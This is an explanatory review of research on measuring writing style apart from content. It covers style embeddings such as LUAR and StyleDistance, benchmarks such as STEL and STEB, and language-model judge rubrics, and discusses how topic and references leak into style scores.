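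Wang describes a stricter experiment that used parallel translations of the Bible, where the content of each passage is known exactly. Researchers trained a classifier to tell styles apart on data in which content always predicted the style. It was right 94.9% of the time on similar data but only 55.3% when content no longer helped, against 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on data where content was useless scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. The network could therefore learn the styles, but it learned little about them when content was enough to tell them apart.

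### Three training designs

LUAR, a widely used model from 2021, has no content control. It combines several excerpts by one author into a single embedding and relies on the number and variety of its training authors to favour habits that persist across subjects. Wang and colleagues, who trained a version on the Reddit histories of about a million people, point out that these habits may not all be stylistic.

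Wegmann and colleagues trained their best model on 210,000 triplets from 100 Reddit forums, drawing each negative from the same conversation as its anchor. This control needs no topic labels, but it works only for collections that record who replied to whom. Even within a conversation, content can identify an author. If one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the same person probably didn't write both.

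Another weakness is that the topic of the positives is not controlled. About 27% came from the same conversation as the anchor and 56% from the same forum. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows a triplet in which the anchor and the positive both praise a Spider-Man game, while the negative complains that there is no Android version. The network could match the anchor to the positive by topic.

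StyleDistance avoids the problem by using artificial texts. Patel and colleagues chose 40 features of style, such as contractions, long words and the active voice, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each. The sentences in a pair should say the same thing, but only one has the feature. A triplet for the active voice looks like this:

- Anchor: "I adored the Dolce & Gabbana mauve leather creation with a signature lock."
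- Positive: "I observed the impact rising temperatures had on tropical diseases."
- Negative: the anchor's sentence in the passive, ending "was adored by me".

Matching by topic now gives the wrong answer, so the network has to use the grammar. In half of the triplets the negative paraphrases the anchor, and in the other half it paraphrases the positive. The main version of StyleDistance was trained on equal amounts of artificial text and the Reddit triplets of Wegmann and colleagues, and a second version was trained only on artificial text.

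Students who checked a sample agreed with the intended label 92% of the time. But the 40 features include positive sentiment, which is content under the linguistic definition of style, so training on pairs that differ in sentiment leads the network to treat a difference in content as a difference in style. An embedding trained this way could give a report a lower style score because its news is bad.

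### Choosing between style and content

STEL, the paraphrase test from *Does It Capture STEL?*, covers formality, complexity, contractions and the replacement of letters with digits, as in "numb3r". The drug trial sentences can illustrate it, with one addition:

| | Formal | Chatty |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | The reference: "The trial enrolled 240 patients, and the drug cut deaths by 12%." | Candidate A: "They signed up 240 patients, and deaths fell 12% with the drug!" |
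| Schools | Candidate C: "The survey covered 310 schools, and the scheme cut absences by 9%." | "They surveyed 310 schools, and absences fell 9% with the scheme!" |

In STEL, a model is given the two sentences about the trial in order and has to put the two sentences about the school in the same order of style. Topic can't help, because both school sentences are equally far from the trial in subject. But a model can pass while giving content far more weight than style, because the test never requires a choice between a sentence that matches in content and one that matches in style.

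Wegmann and colleagues added STEL-or-Content, which tests whether a model matches texts by style or by content. The model receives an anchor text, such as the reference, and must match it with either A, which has the same content, or C, which has the same style. The correct answer is C, but ROUGE-1 would score A higher.

RoBERTa, the network that Wegmann and colleagues started from, was correct in 5% of cases before any training on style. Training without content control raised this to 24%. Accuracy rose to 32% when the negative examples came from the same forum, and to 42% when they came from the same conversation.

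Random guessing would score 0.5, so even the best of these models picked the sentence with the same content more than half the time. Scores also varied widely between the features that make up the average. The conversation-controlled model scored 0.69 for formality, but 0.24 for complexity, 0.04 for contractions and 0.03 for digits in words.

Patel and colleagues later ran the test with emoji as a fifth feature and gave every feature equal weight. This lowered the conversation-controlled model's average to 0.22, because formality and complexity made up most of the original test.

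| Model | Formality | Complexity | Digits | Contractions | Emoji | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no style training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| LUAR | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Conversation-controlled | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| StyleDistance, artificial text only | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

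StyleDistance had an advantage because its artificial sentences covered all five features. When Patel and colleagues trained the artificial-text version without those features, its average fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Removing related features as well lowered it to 0.18. That is still above LUAR and untrained RoBERTa, so some of the learning carried over to features left out of its training.

Part of the failure comes from the test itself. In a contraction item, the wrong answer may match the anchor in length, vocabulary and sentence structure and differ only in having "cannot" instead of "can't", so a reasonable judge of overall style might choose it. Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with formality. The test guarantees only that one sentence in each pair is more formal than the other, so two versions of one sentence can be closer in formality than the supposed match. A perfect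 style measure might therefore score less than 1.

A high score can be misleading too. A program that measured similarity of meaning and reversed the sign would choose the sentence with different content every time and score close to 1 without measuring style. Conversation control could encourage this behaviour, because all of its negatives share a conversation with the anchor and only 27% of its positives do, which makes shared content a sign of different authors.

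The other tests suggest that Wegmann and colleagues' model did more than avoid shared content. A model that only did that would do no better than guessing on STEL, where theirs scored 0.71. It would also do badly at recognising authors when the different-author texts were on other subjects, but their model's AUC was slightly higher on those texts than on texts from the same conversation.

But 0.71 on STEL was lower than the 0.80 that RoBERTa scored before training. The score fell on complexity and digits. Wegmann and colleagues inspected 55 complexity items that the network had answered correctly only before training and found 50 of them ambiguous, so the fall in complexity may be partly noise. StyleDistance lost less, scoring 0.87 on the five-feature version of STEL, compared with 0.90 for RoBERTa before training and 0.77 for the conversation-controlled model.

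### A benchmark with two definitions of style

STEB, which Rivera Soto and colleagues published in June 2026, compares 40 models on 96 datasets in seven languages. It has two overall scores because researchers disagree on what a style embedding should do. Both scores are based on the English datasets.

The operational score defines style as whatever the field's own tests measure. It averages results on five kinds of task: grouping texts, deciding whether two texts belong together, ordering texts by style, finding an author's other texts, and predicting linguistic features from the embedding. Datasets that rank the models similarly count as a group, so that a popular type of test doesn't dominate. Even so, 58 of the 96 datasets concern authorship, and topic can help a model score well on those.

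The definitional score defines style as a set of distinctive patterns in language. It gives equal weight to three abilities: recognising varieties of language such as dialects, genres and individual authors; detecting linguistic features; and matching texts by style rather than content. The third is tested with an extended form of STEL-or-Content, in which some items require a model to put several texts in order, so guessing would succeed less than half the time.

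The table gives results out of 100. The retrieval score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first search result by the right author.

| Model | Author retrieval | Content independence | Operational score | Definitional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 77.64 | 10.57 | 50.82 | 43.59 |
| Conversation-controlled | 45.87 | 32.31 | 45.61 | 48.64 |
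| StyleDistance | 49.61 | 44.23 | 49.33 | 56.06 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, no style training | 63.24 | 18.72 | 48.69 | 45.84 |
| E5-large-v2, general-purpose | 49.91 | 5.22 | 41.79 | 38.04 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, general-purpose | 35.17 | 24.10 | 34.72 | 38.85 |

No model is best on every measure. LUAR is the best at finding authors, but it scores only 0.106 for content independence on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.323 for the conversation-controlled model. StyleDistance has the highest definitional score, and STAR, another model trained on same-author pairs, is the best at grouping texts.

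Which model scores higher depends on the definition used. StyleDistance leads LUAR by 12.5 points on the definitional score, but 11.2 of those points come from content independence, and the models are nearly level on the other two abilities. StyleDistance was also trained on two of the eleven datasets used to test content independence and one of the seven used to test linguistic features. Rivera Soto and colleagues report that without those datasets, its lead over the conversation-controlled model in content independence shrinks from 12 points to about 2. Training on artificial text may therefore be only slightly better than conversation control at removing topic.

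Qwen3-Embedding-8B again shows why content independence needs a second measure. It scores more than twice as high as LUAR on it, but is the weakest model in the table at finding authors. An embedding that responds erratically to both style and content will sometimes favor style by chance, so it can outscore one that reliably follows content and almost never favors style.

General-purpose embeddings do poorly overall because they are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. But they can score very well on authorship tests that don't control for topic. In one set of STEB tests, a model decides whether two passages share an author, at three levels of difficulty. Topic is a strong clue at the easy level and no help at the hard level. Scores are AUC values out of 100, so guessing gives 50.

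| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2, general-purpose | 87.36 | 66.33 | 44.30 |
| LUAR | 86.60 | 75.92 | 61.23 |
| Conversation-controlled | 79.39 | 70.74 | 65.56 |
| StyleDistance | 75.52 | 69.17 | 62.18 |

An embedding trained on meaning slightly outscored LUAR at the easy level but did worse than chance at the hard level. LUAR lost 25 points between the two levels, and the conversation-controlled model lost 14. But LUAR's score at the hard level is only about four points below the best, so it must respond to much more than topic.

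Using topic can help find authors. An investigator linking two accounts may not care whether the evidence is punctuation or a shared interest in orchids. In a small retrieval test, LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, which used at least 750 times as much computation. Topic is a problem for a style score, because a candidate text could gain points by repeating the subject matter of the style sample. Patel and colleagues raise this objection to the common practice of using LUAR to score machine imitations.

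STEB's results in the other six languages are less settled. The conversation-controlled model and StyleDistance, both trained on English, beat two multilingual style embeddings when Rivera Soto and colleagues split long texts and averaged the parts. When they cut long texts short instead, one of the multilingual models came first.

### How much of LUAR's success is style?

Wang and colleagues tried to find out by masking content words in the text used to train LUAR. In one version, they replaced every noun with a blank marker. In another, they also replaced the main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which hid nearly half of the words. They then tested LUAR on unmasked text from Reddit, Amazon reviews and fan fiction.

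Masking nouns barely changed how well LUAR found authors, and heavier masking usually lowered its scores only modestly. When LUAR was trained on fan fiction, masking only names raised its scores on all three collections. About 35% of the nouns in fan fiction are names, compared with 20% to 22% in the other collections, so the version without masking had probably learned to recognise characters and places.

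These results show that a network can identify authors without most of the content words, but not that LUAR ignores those words when they are available, because the masked versions couldn't use them. Masking has hurt other learned models more. Wang describes a multilingual model whose success rate fell from 22.6% to 19.1% when researchers masked words by grammatical class, even though similar masking improved the classical grammar model LambdaG on every collection. A network may use an author's favourite nouns and verbs in ways that methods based on simple counts can't.

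The second experiment tested LUAR after ordinary training. Wang and colleagues used a program to paraphrase the texts they searched with, but left the collection unchanged. If LUAR relied on topic, it should still find the right author from a paraphrase. They compared LUAR with SBERT, a general-purpose embedding. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which range from 0 to 1.

| Collection | LUAR, original | LUAR, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
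|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |

After paraphrasing, LUAR lost 90% of its score on Reddit and fell to exactly the level of SBERT, which measures meaning. Nearly all of its advantage over SBERT came from wording that the paraphraser had changed. On fan fiction, LUAR kept 43% of its score, which fits the evidence that it had learned names and settings there.

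The main doubt is that the automatic paraphraser may have changed what the posts say. Wang and colleagues discarded the half of the posts with the lowest BERTScore, but this filter is weak because BERTScore can rate a reversed statement above a true paraphrase. SBERT's results are a better check. SBERT lost only 18% on fan fiction and 40% on Reddit, so much of the topic must have survived. It lost 58% on Amazon reviews, which makes LUAR's 91% loss there harder to attribute to style.

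Wang and colleagues also found that paraphrasing lowered LUAR's scores more when it was trained on more authors, by 0.169 with 100,000 authors and by 0.261 with five million. But the models trained on more authors also had higher scores before paraphrasing, and all the models lost about 90% of their original scores. The figures therefore don't show that training on more authors makes LUAR depend more on style.

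LUAR's dependence on wording is compatible with its score of 0.03 on STEL-or-Content because the two results come from different kinds of test. In a Reddit search, a stranger's post rarely says the same thing as the query, so small habits of style can decide the result. STEL-or-Content always includes a text that says the same thing as the query. It also uses single sentences, while Wang and colleagues gave LUAR up to 16 posts at a time because they believed an author's style emerges only over a longer stretch of writing.

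If the same reference is used to judge both facts and style, an accurate candidate will repeat its content, and this overlap will probably raise the candidate's LUAR style score even if the styles differ. Using a style sample on a different subject reduces this risk. Comparing only candidates that answer the same question also helps, because any effect of topic should then be similar for all of them.

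### What the embeddings respond to

Wegmann and colleagues looked inside their model by sorting about 14,800 posts into seven clusters according to their embeddings. Pairs by the same author landed in one cluster 46% of the time, compared with 20% for random sorting. The clearest patterns were small ones:

- In one cluster, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark.
- Another held 67% of the posts that used "i" for "I", and most of those with "didnt".
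- In a third, 90% of posts used a curly apostrophe, which hardly ever occurred elsewhere.
- In a fourth, 72% of posts contained line breaks.

None of these patterns depends on topic, but the shape of an apostrophe often depends on the keyboard or app rather than the writer. A generated text could lose style points because of its software's default characters. A developer can avoid this by converting apostrophes, quotation marks and line breaks to one format before scoring. The researchers found these patterns by eye, so the model may also use subtler ones they missed.

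Some researchers have tried to make embeddings explain themselves in words. LISA gives each number in its embedding a meaning by training on a language model's descriptions of texts, but it scores below most other style embeddings on STEB. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, object that such descriptions can contain the language model's own biases and inventions. They start from instructions instead, so that the right description is known in advance:

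1. They collected 1,010 style instructions in 26 categories, such as "Use short, punchy words" and "Use humor to engage".
2. Three language models answered 300,000 real questions while following random combinations of up to ten instructions, which produced 1.8 million answers.
3. A style embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers.
4. A decoder learned to reproduce the original instructions from those numbers alone.

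According to a judge model, the decoder recovered the instructions 43% better than a language model that read the answer itself. The embedding must therefore contain a lot of information about tone, structure and word choice. Kim and Jurgens also used the decoded instructions to imitate human writers. These imitations were 26% closer to the target in embedding distance than those by models that worked from the text directly.

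The method can't show how much information about topic the embedding contains, because the decoder was trained to describe only style. It also doesn't show how much each feature contributes to a cosine score. An embedding could encode humour accurately even if humour has almost no effect on the score compared with subject matter. The study used a different embedding model from the three compared above, so its strengths may differ from theirs.

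Same-author training also assumes that each person has one style. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, tested this on Reddit comments, books, emails and Wikipedia contributions by 40,000 authors. They fitted between one and seven clusters to the embeddings of each author's texts and kept the number that best predicted further texts by that author. The best number was one in only 21% of cases, two to four in 61%, and five or more in 18%.

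Modelling several styles per author also improved identification with StyleDistance, which makes it less likely that topic produced such clusters, though StyleDistance doesn't ignore topic completely. An average over someone's emails and essays may describe a style that person never uses. A candidate email could closely match the person's real emails and still be far from that average, which is another reason to use a style sample in the candidate's own genre.

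## Can a model judge score style and content separately with a rubric?

A rubric can make a judge model return separate marks for style and content, but those marks aren't necessarily independent. If the judge compares both style and content with the same reference, a candidate that makes different points from the reference will usually lose style marks as well as content marks, because different points need different words.

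Existing rubrics differ in what the judge sees and what it returns. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares a machine's reply with what a particular person really wrote and uses one overall mark. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) uses nine marks, based on a list of style features called StylePrism. *MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates personalised text with ExPerT, a 2025 method that lists the points in each text before comparing them. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) presents PSALM, a copyright-analysis framework that splits each kind of similarity into weighted parts.

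| Design | What the judge sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| TwinVoice | A message, the person's real reply and the generated reply | Two yes-or-no verdicts on content, a three-level verdict on style, and one mark from 1 to 5 |
| StylePrism | The task, the candidate and one reference | Five style marks and four task-quality marks, each from 1 to 5 |
| ExPerT | The candidate and one reference | A content score and a style score |
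| PSALM | A source text and a candidate | One of five levels for each of ten qualities |

### One mark for opinion, logic and style

TwinVoice tests whether a language model can reply as a particular person would. Its 5,687 test items come from Chinese microblogs, Telegram chats and eight novels. Each item gives the model some of the person's earlier writing and a new message or scene to respond to.

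Du and colleagues name six abilities that the task requires. Three concern content: keeping to the person's opinions, recalling facts from their history, and reasoning as they do. The other three concern style: matching the person's favorite words (lexical fidelity), tone, and syntax.

These abilities are labels for the test items, and the judge doesn't score replies on them. GPT-5 read each real reply, chose the ability most needed to reproduce it, and marked each of the six as present or absent. For example, a reply that repeats someone's habitual "OMG" is a lexical item. A model can fail that item by expressing the wrong opinion, so a low score on lexical items doesn't show that the model chose the wrong words.

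GPT-5 checks whether a generated reply's opinion and reasoning match those of the real reply, rates the style match as high, medium or low, and then gives a single score from 1 to 5. A reply gets 2 for a major failure in any of the three areas, such as a distorted opinion or a completely different style. In the drug trial example, candidate A (true but chatty) might get 2 or 3, and candidate B (which reverses the result) 1 or 2. That order would suit a content score, but a reader can't tell from a 2 whether the facts or the style were wrong.

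The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show how hard the overall mark is to interpret. In the multiple-choice test, the model had to pick the right reply from four options.

| Source | Multiple choice | Overall mark for its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Microblogs | 53.9% | 2.67 |
| Telegram chats | 84.4% | 1.67 |
| Novels | 90.2% | 2.02 |

All seven models in the comparison had their lowest multiple-choice accuracy on microblogs but their highest overall marks there. The wrong options partly explain the low accuracy, because those for microblogs were real replies by other users, while a language model wrote those for novels. But the wrong options don't affect the overall mark, and that mark doesn't show whether the microblog replies were closer to the reference in opinion or in style. The judge's separate verdicts might show this, but the published tables give only the overall mark.

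Average marks also ranged only from 1.88 to 2.13, although multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 46% to 76%. Even the best average, GPT-5-Chat's, was barely above the level for a major failure. The judge agreed with three human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was on the combined mark.

The paper is inconsistent about which abilities are weakest. The abstract names syntax and memory, the introduction names tone and memory, and the conclusion names memory and the stability of opinions. The tables have no figures by ability that could show which version is correct.

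The low results for memory may partly come from the labelling. The instructions to GPT-5 suggested memory or syntax as the main label for very generic replies that showed no clear ability. Such replies give a model little to imitate, so they could lower the scores for both labels.

Du and colleagues also found that the models ranked in much the same order on every ability, and concluded that stronger systems improve fairly evenly. But overlapping labels and a combined score could also produce this pattern.

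### Nine marks against one reference

Patel and colleagues (a different team from the one that built StyleDistance) worked with LongLaMP, a benchmark in which a model writes a scientific abstract, a product review or a Reddit post as a particular user would. StylePrism lists 28 features of style, from hedging and sentence length to paragraph layout. Their writing method, SP-Refine, uses the list in four steps:

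1. A model reads four of the user's earlier texts and describes each feature, with quotations as evidence.
2. It drafts the new text from the earlier texts, without seeing this profile.
3. It revises the draft to fit the profile, then scores the result against the earlier texts on five style criteria.
4. It revises again, starting with the criteria that scored lowest.

A separate judge, GPT-5.4-nano, then compared the output with what the user actually wrote. Its style score is the average of its marks for vocabulary, syntax, tone, discourse (how the text is organised) and formatting. Its task-quality score is the average of its marks for coverage, factuality, fluency and length.

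The study tested three language models on each of three tasks, for nine settings in total. The baseline showed each model the same four earlier texts with only a short instruction, such as to follow their patterns. SP-Refine had a higher style score than the baseline in eight of the nine settings, and scored 0.21 points higher on average. Its task quality score was higher in seven settings, and its ROUGE and METEOR scores were higher in 25 of 27 comparisons, with an average gain of 10.2%. Because nearly all the scores rose together, these results can't show whether they measure different things.

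Revising DeepSeek's drafts lowered ROUGE and METEOR in eight of nine comparisons across the three tasks, by up to 0.010. The judge's style score rose on abstracts and reviews but fell slightly on Reddit posts, from 2.32 to 2.28. According to Patel and colleagues, the likely explanation is that revision swapped words the draft happened to share with the reference for phrases typical of the user's other texts.

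| Measure | Abstracts, draft | Abstracts, revised | Reviews, draft | Reviews, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 2.92 | 2.93 | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| Syntax | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Tone | 3.88 | 3.90 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| Discourse | 3.19 | 3.18 | 2.63 | 2.69 |
| Formatting | 3.83 | 4.26 | 2.31 | 3.37 |
| Style score | 3.40 | 3.49 | 2.47 | 2.69 |
| Coverage | 3.13 | 3.23 | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| Factuality | 3.32 | 3.23 | 3.09 | 3.02 |
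| ROUGE-L | 0.273 | 0.264 | 0.186 | 0.185 |

Formatting accounts for nearly all of the rise in style marks. On reviews, the other four style marks averaged 2.51 before revision and 2.52 after. Formatting is also the easiest quality to separate from content, because bullets and headings look the same on any subject. The comparison shows that the formatting mark can rise while word overlap falls, but it provides little evidence about vocabulary, syntax or tone.

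Factuality fell on all three tasks, even though DeepSeek had instructions not to change or add facts. Coverage rose slightly on all three, so a single content score would have hidden these opposite changes.

### How one reference mixes the marks

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their style score "partly reflects content similarity", because the judge compares both style and content with the reference. A candidate gets 5 for vocabulary only if its word choices are indistinguishable from the reference's, but word choice depends on what the writer is saying. Candidate C, about the schools, has the reference's register and sentence structure, but it would lose vocabulary marks because "survey", "schools" and "absences" don't appear in the reference. Candidate B changes one word, so it would lose almost none.

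The problem is worse in LongLaMP because the task leaves much of the content open. For a Reddit post, the model gets a summary averaging 28 tokens, while the user's real post averages 263. A model that imitated the user's voice perfectly would still have to invent most of the details, and few of its specific words would match. The highest average vocabulary mark was 1.63 for Reddit posts, 1.94 for reviews and 2.93 for abstracts. Abstracts also follow stricter conventions, which probably explains some of the difference.

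The average marks fit this explanation. The study compared six methods of generating text in each of the nine settings. Across the six methods, vocabulary and coverage correlate positively in eight of the nine settings, and the median correlation is 0.88. Vocabulary and factuality correlate positively in six settings and negatively in three.

The judge's instructions may explain the difference. They define coverage by comparison with the reference, but a top mark for factuality requires every claim to have a basis in the task itself. The evidence is weak because each correlation rests on only six averages. Showing a model the right earlier texts could also improve its vocabulary and its coverage for separate reasons.

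One reference is also a small sample of someone's style. Patel and colleagues describe an author whose earlier abstracts were impersonal, so the profile included advice against using the first person. The author's next abstract, which served as the reference, used "we propose" and "we derive". A candidate that followed the author's usual style would have lost marks for it.

In another set of runs, Patel and colleagues let the reviser see the reference but told it not to copy. Of DeepSeek's revised abstracts, 57% shared an eight-word span with the reference that appeared in neither the task nor the user's earlier texts, compared with 13% of the first drafts. ROUGE-L on abstracts rose from 0.273 to 0.400. When the researchers repeated the revision on a sample of items without showing the reference, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.014 on any task with any of the three models. The large gain therefore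 came from the reference, and the instruction did not reliably prevent copying.

The paper doesn't report separate style scores for these runs, but one result suggests that the judge favored the copies. For each item, the judge chose between the first draft and a version written with the reference in view, based on the average of its style and task-quality scores. The abstracts it chose had an average ROUGE-L of 0.393, close to the 0.400 for the reference-aided versions, so it probably chose those versions in most cases. The combined score can't show how much the copying raised the style scores.

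It would be better to judge content against the reference and style against the user's other texts. SP-Refine already scores the style of its own revisions this way, though only to guide further changes. However, it uses the four earlier texts most relevant to the task, so they probably share subject matter with the candidate.

### Listing each text's points before comparing them

According to Lai and colleagues, ExPerT, by Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, first breaks the reference and the candidate into small points about content and style, then measures how well the two texts agree on each kind of point. A judge can also answer yes or no for each trait on a fixed list.

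A rubric can describe a stylistic habit without tying it to particular words. For the drug trial reference, the style points might be "formal register" and "two clauses joined by 'and'". Candidate C matches both, although it shares none of the reference's content.

Lai and colleagues give a real example of this kind. The reference headline announces a fashion collection by H&M and ends with "(PHOTOS)". One system's headline had the same ending but was about a different person and topic. A judge using a list of points would count the ending as a match in style and the subject as a mismatch in content.

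The lists depend on sorting each item correctly as style or content, but a hedge such as "may have cut deaths" could go in either. StylePrism has the same difficulty because one of its 28 features is the user's specialist vocabulary. Its profile of someone who writes papers on computer networks recorded heavy use of networking terms, which describes the writer's subject as much as their style.

Lai and colleagues used ExPerT to evaluate MIRROR, a method for training personalised models. During training, a model writes a text from the user's history and the task. The same model also predicts each next word when given the user's real text (the reference), and training moves the first set of predictions towards the second. This is meant to teach the model the user's preferences without making it copy the reference's wording. A variant, MIRROR-F, also trains the model directly on informative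 words, such as names and numbers, that appear in both the reference and the input.

The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave MIRROR-F the highest combined score of the trained methods on all three tasks, at both model sizes. The table shows the judge's scores for abstracts written by the smaller model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. PerCE and NextQuill are fine-tuning methods that give more weight to words that seem to reflect a user's preferences.

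| Method | Content | Style | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.669 | 8.36 | 7.523 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.563 | 7.99 | 6.808 |
| PerCE | 0.492 | 7.81 | 6.365 |
| NextQuill | 0.542 | 8.00 | 6.708 |
| MIRROR | 0.671 | 8.33 | 7.522 |
| MIRROR-F | 0.685 | 8.39 | 7.620 |

The content and style scores in this table have a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is 0.98 for abstracts by the larger model, which has 4 billion parameters, and 0.30 for news headlines by the smaller model. These figures come from only six methods, but they show that listing style and content separately in a rubric doesn't guarantee that their scores will vary independently.

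Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the style score from 8.36 to 7.99, even though it used people's own writing. The training may have damaged the model's writing in general, or the style score may have fallen because the content was worse. A test that changed only the content could distinguish these explanations.

### How much each criterion should count

Combining several marks requires weights. ExPerT's combined scores in the table match a simple average once content is on the same ten-point scale:

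combined = (10 × content + style) / 2

Even with equal weights, differences in content determine most of the ranking because content scores vary more than style scores. In the table, content scores range over 1.93 points on the ten-point scale, and style scores over only 0.58.

The choice of weights can also change which method scores higher. When GPT-5.4-nano wrote reviews, SP-Refine beat the baseline on vocabulary, syntax, tone and discourse by 0.03 to 0.07 points, but scored 1.91 on formatting against the baseline's 2.89. Each criterion counted for 20%, so SP-Refine's style score was lower, at 2.18 against 2.34. SP-Refine would have beaten the baseline only if formatting had counted for less than about 5%.

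The formatting problem may come mostly from the prompt rather than the users' styles. The prompt labelled the parts of each sample review with terms such as "Rating:" and "Product:", which the model may have copied. Patel and colleagues list removing such artefacts as a next step.

Scharrenberg and Sun chose unequal weights for PSALM. European copyright law can protect distinctive expression even when nobody has copied it word for word, so they wanted a measure that goes beyond overlap. PSALM has ten evaluators. Two cover writing style and narrative voice, four cover characters, plot, scenes and fictional worlds, and four cover possible defences such as parody. In the writing-style evaluator, the judge compares six features and then chooses one of five levels for overall similarity. The instructions give these weights:

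| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 20–25% |
| Sentence structure | 20–25% |
| Rhythm | 15–20% |
| Rhetorical patterns, such as questions and repetition | 15–20% |
| Organisation of paragraphs and connecting words | 15–20% |
| Tone and voice | About 5% |

Scharrenberg and Sun give two reasons for these weights. Studies of authorship find that vocabulary and syntax distinguish writers well, while tone depends more on the topic and is less stable. Wording and sentence construction are also closer to what copyright protects than general mood, which may belong to a genre.

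The first reason only partly supports the weight for vocabulary. Much of the evidence from authorship studies concerns how often writers use function words, whereas PSALM's vocabulary question covers word variety, length and formality. Formality is usually part of tone, so tone influences the score more than its 5% weight suggests.

The weights suit copyright better than personal imitation. A manager who asks a model to draft emails may care far more about an unfriendly tone than about sentence length. StylePrism's simple average gives tone 20%, which may be closer to what that manager needs. Scharrenberg and Sun describe their weights as heuristic and haven't calibrated them against legal experts' decisions.

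PSALM also leaves the weighting to the judge. The prompt lists the percentages, but no program uses them to weight the six results. The judge might follow them loosely or ignore them. Changing the percentages in the prompt and scoring the same texts again would show whether they affect the verdict.

The vocabulary question has a clear advantage over StylePrism's because it instructs the judge to ignore what the texts say and compare general properties of their vocabulary. Candidate C could then score well despite having different nouns. But the question may miss a writer's favourite words, which StylePrism records.

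### Testing whether the criteria are independent

Correlations between criteria, like those with human ratings, depend on which texts are compared. In PSALM's main experiment, an extreme case, Scharrenberg and Sun trained a small Llama model on passages from older Dutch literature, translated into English and modern Dutch. On one set of English passages, the average style score rose from 0.18 to 1.00 and the content score from 0.21 to 0.99. Overlap scores also reached 1.00, so the model was reproducing the passages word for word. An exact copy would get full marks on any sound measure of style or content.

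Scharrenberg and Sun then used an unlearning method, which trains a model to stop producing chosen texts. For those texts, BLEU and ROUGE fell to about 0.15 to 0.20, and the two style scores fell to about 0.25 to 0.35. They conclude that unlearning removes literal copying more fully than style. But the scales aren't comparable, because PSALM defines 0.3 as "somewhat different" and ROUGE has no such definition for 0.2. Content scores also fell, to between 0.15 and 0.35, so this experiment didn't separate style from content either.

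A low correlation can mislead too, because random errors in the marks hide real connections. If two criteria have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, where 1 means no random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

If the true correlation between style and content scores is 0.9 and each score has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation would be only 0.54. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the two scores are independent, when their unreliability has lowered the correlation.

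Scoring the same texts repeatedly gives an estimate of this reliability. Scharrenberg and Sun made five pairs of texts for each PSALM evaluator, one for each level of similarity, and had the judge score every pair five times. More than 80% of the 250 results were within 0.1 of the intended score, and fewer than 5% were more than one level away. The evaluators for character similarity and pastiche were the least accurate. Lai and colleagues repeated their training three times but set the judge to score deterministically, so their averages don't measure how much a judge's scores vary.

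A judge can also make the same mistake every time. Repeated runs reveal more if the developer checks whether the marks move together. Suppose the judge scores the same text 20 times, and its vocabulary and coverage marks rise and fall together. The text hasn't changed, so the judge's general impression must be affecting both marks. Asking for each mark in a separate call may reduce this effect, because the judge can't adjust one mark to fit another it has just given.

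The most direct test changes one quality and checks the marks that should stay the same. The result can be expressed as a ratio:

spillover = change in the mark that should stay the same / change in the mark that should move

Suppose a judge gives an exact copy of the drug trial reference 5 for content and 5 for style. It then gives candidate B, which keeps the style but changes the facts, 2 for content and 4 for style. The content mark fell by 3 points, as it should, but the style mark also fell by 1, so the spillover from content to style is 1/3. The opposite test, which changes the style and keeps the facts, is also needed because presentation can sway a judge's content mark.

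PSALM's 250 validation results are just enough to cover each evaluator on its own five pairs. They show, for example, that the plot evaluator distinguishes levels of plot similarity, but not that its score stays the same when only the writing style changes. Running all ten evaluators on all 50 pairs would begin to test the latter, if each pair differed in only one quality.

Changing a single fact makes too easy a test for a style criterion. Candidate B keeps nearly all of the reference's words, so a judge that only counted shared words would give it a high style score and appear to have ignored the error. Candidate C is a harder test because it shares only the reference's style. A judge that lowers C's style score is still responding to C's subject.

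## Does the way an answer is written change the verdict on its facts?

Presentation often changes the verdict, even when the facts stay the same. The effect is large for essays and other open-ended answers, and small where a judge can easily check the result. Giving the judge a reference answer probably reduces the effect, but the evidence for that is indirect.

### Early signs that style wins votes

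In 2023, several groups tried to catch up with ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this training improved the models' style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing the difference, so an imitation model could reproduce ChatGPT's style without its accuracy and still get good ratings.

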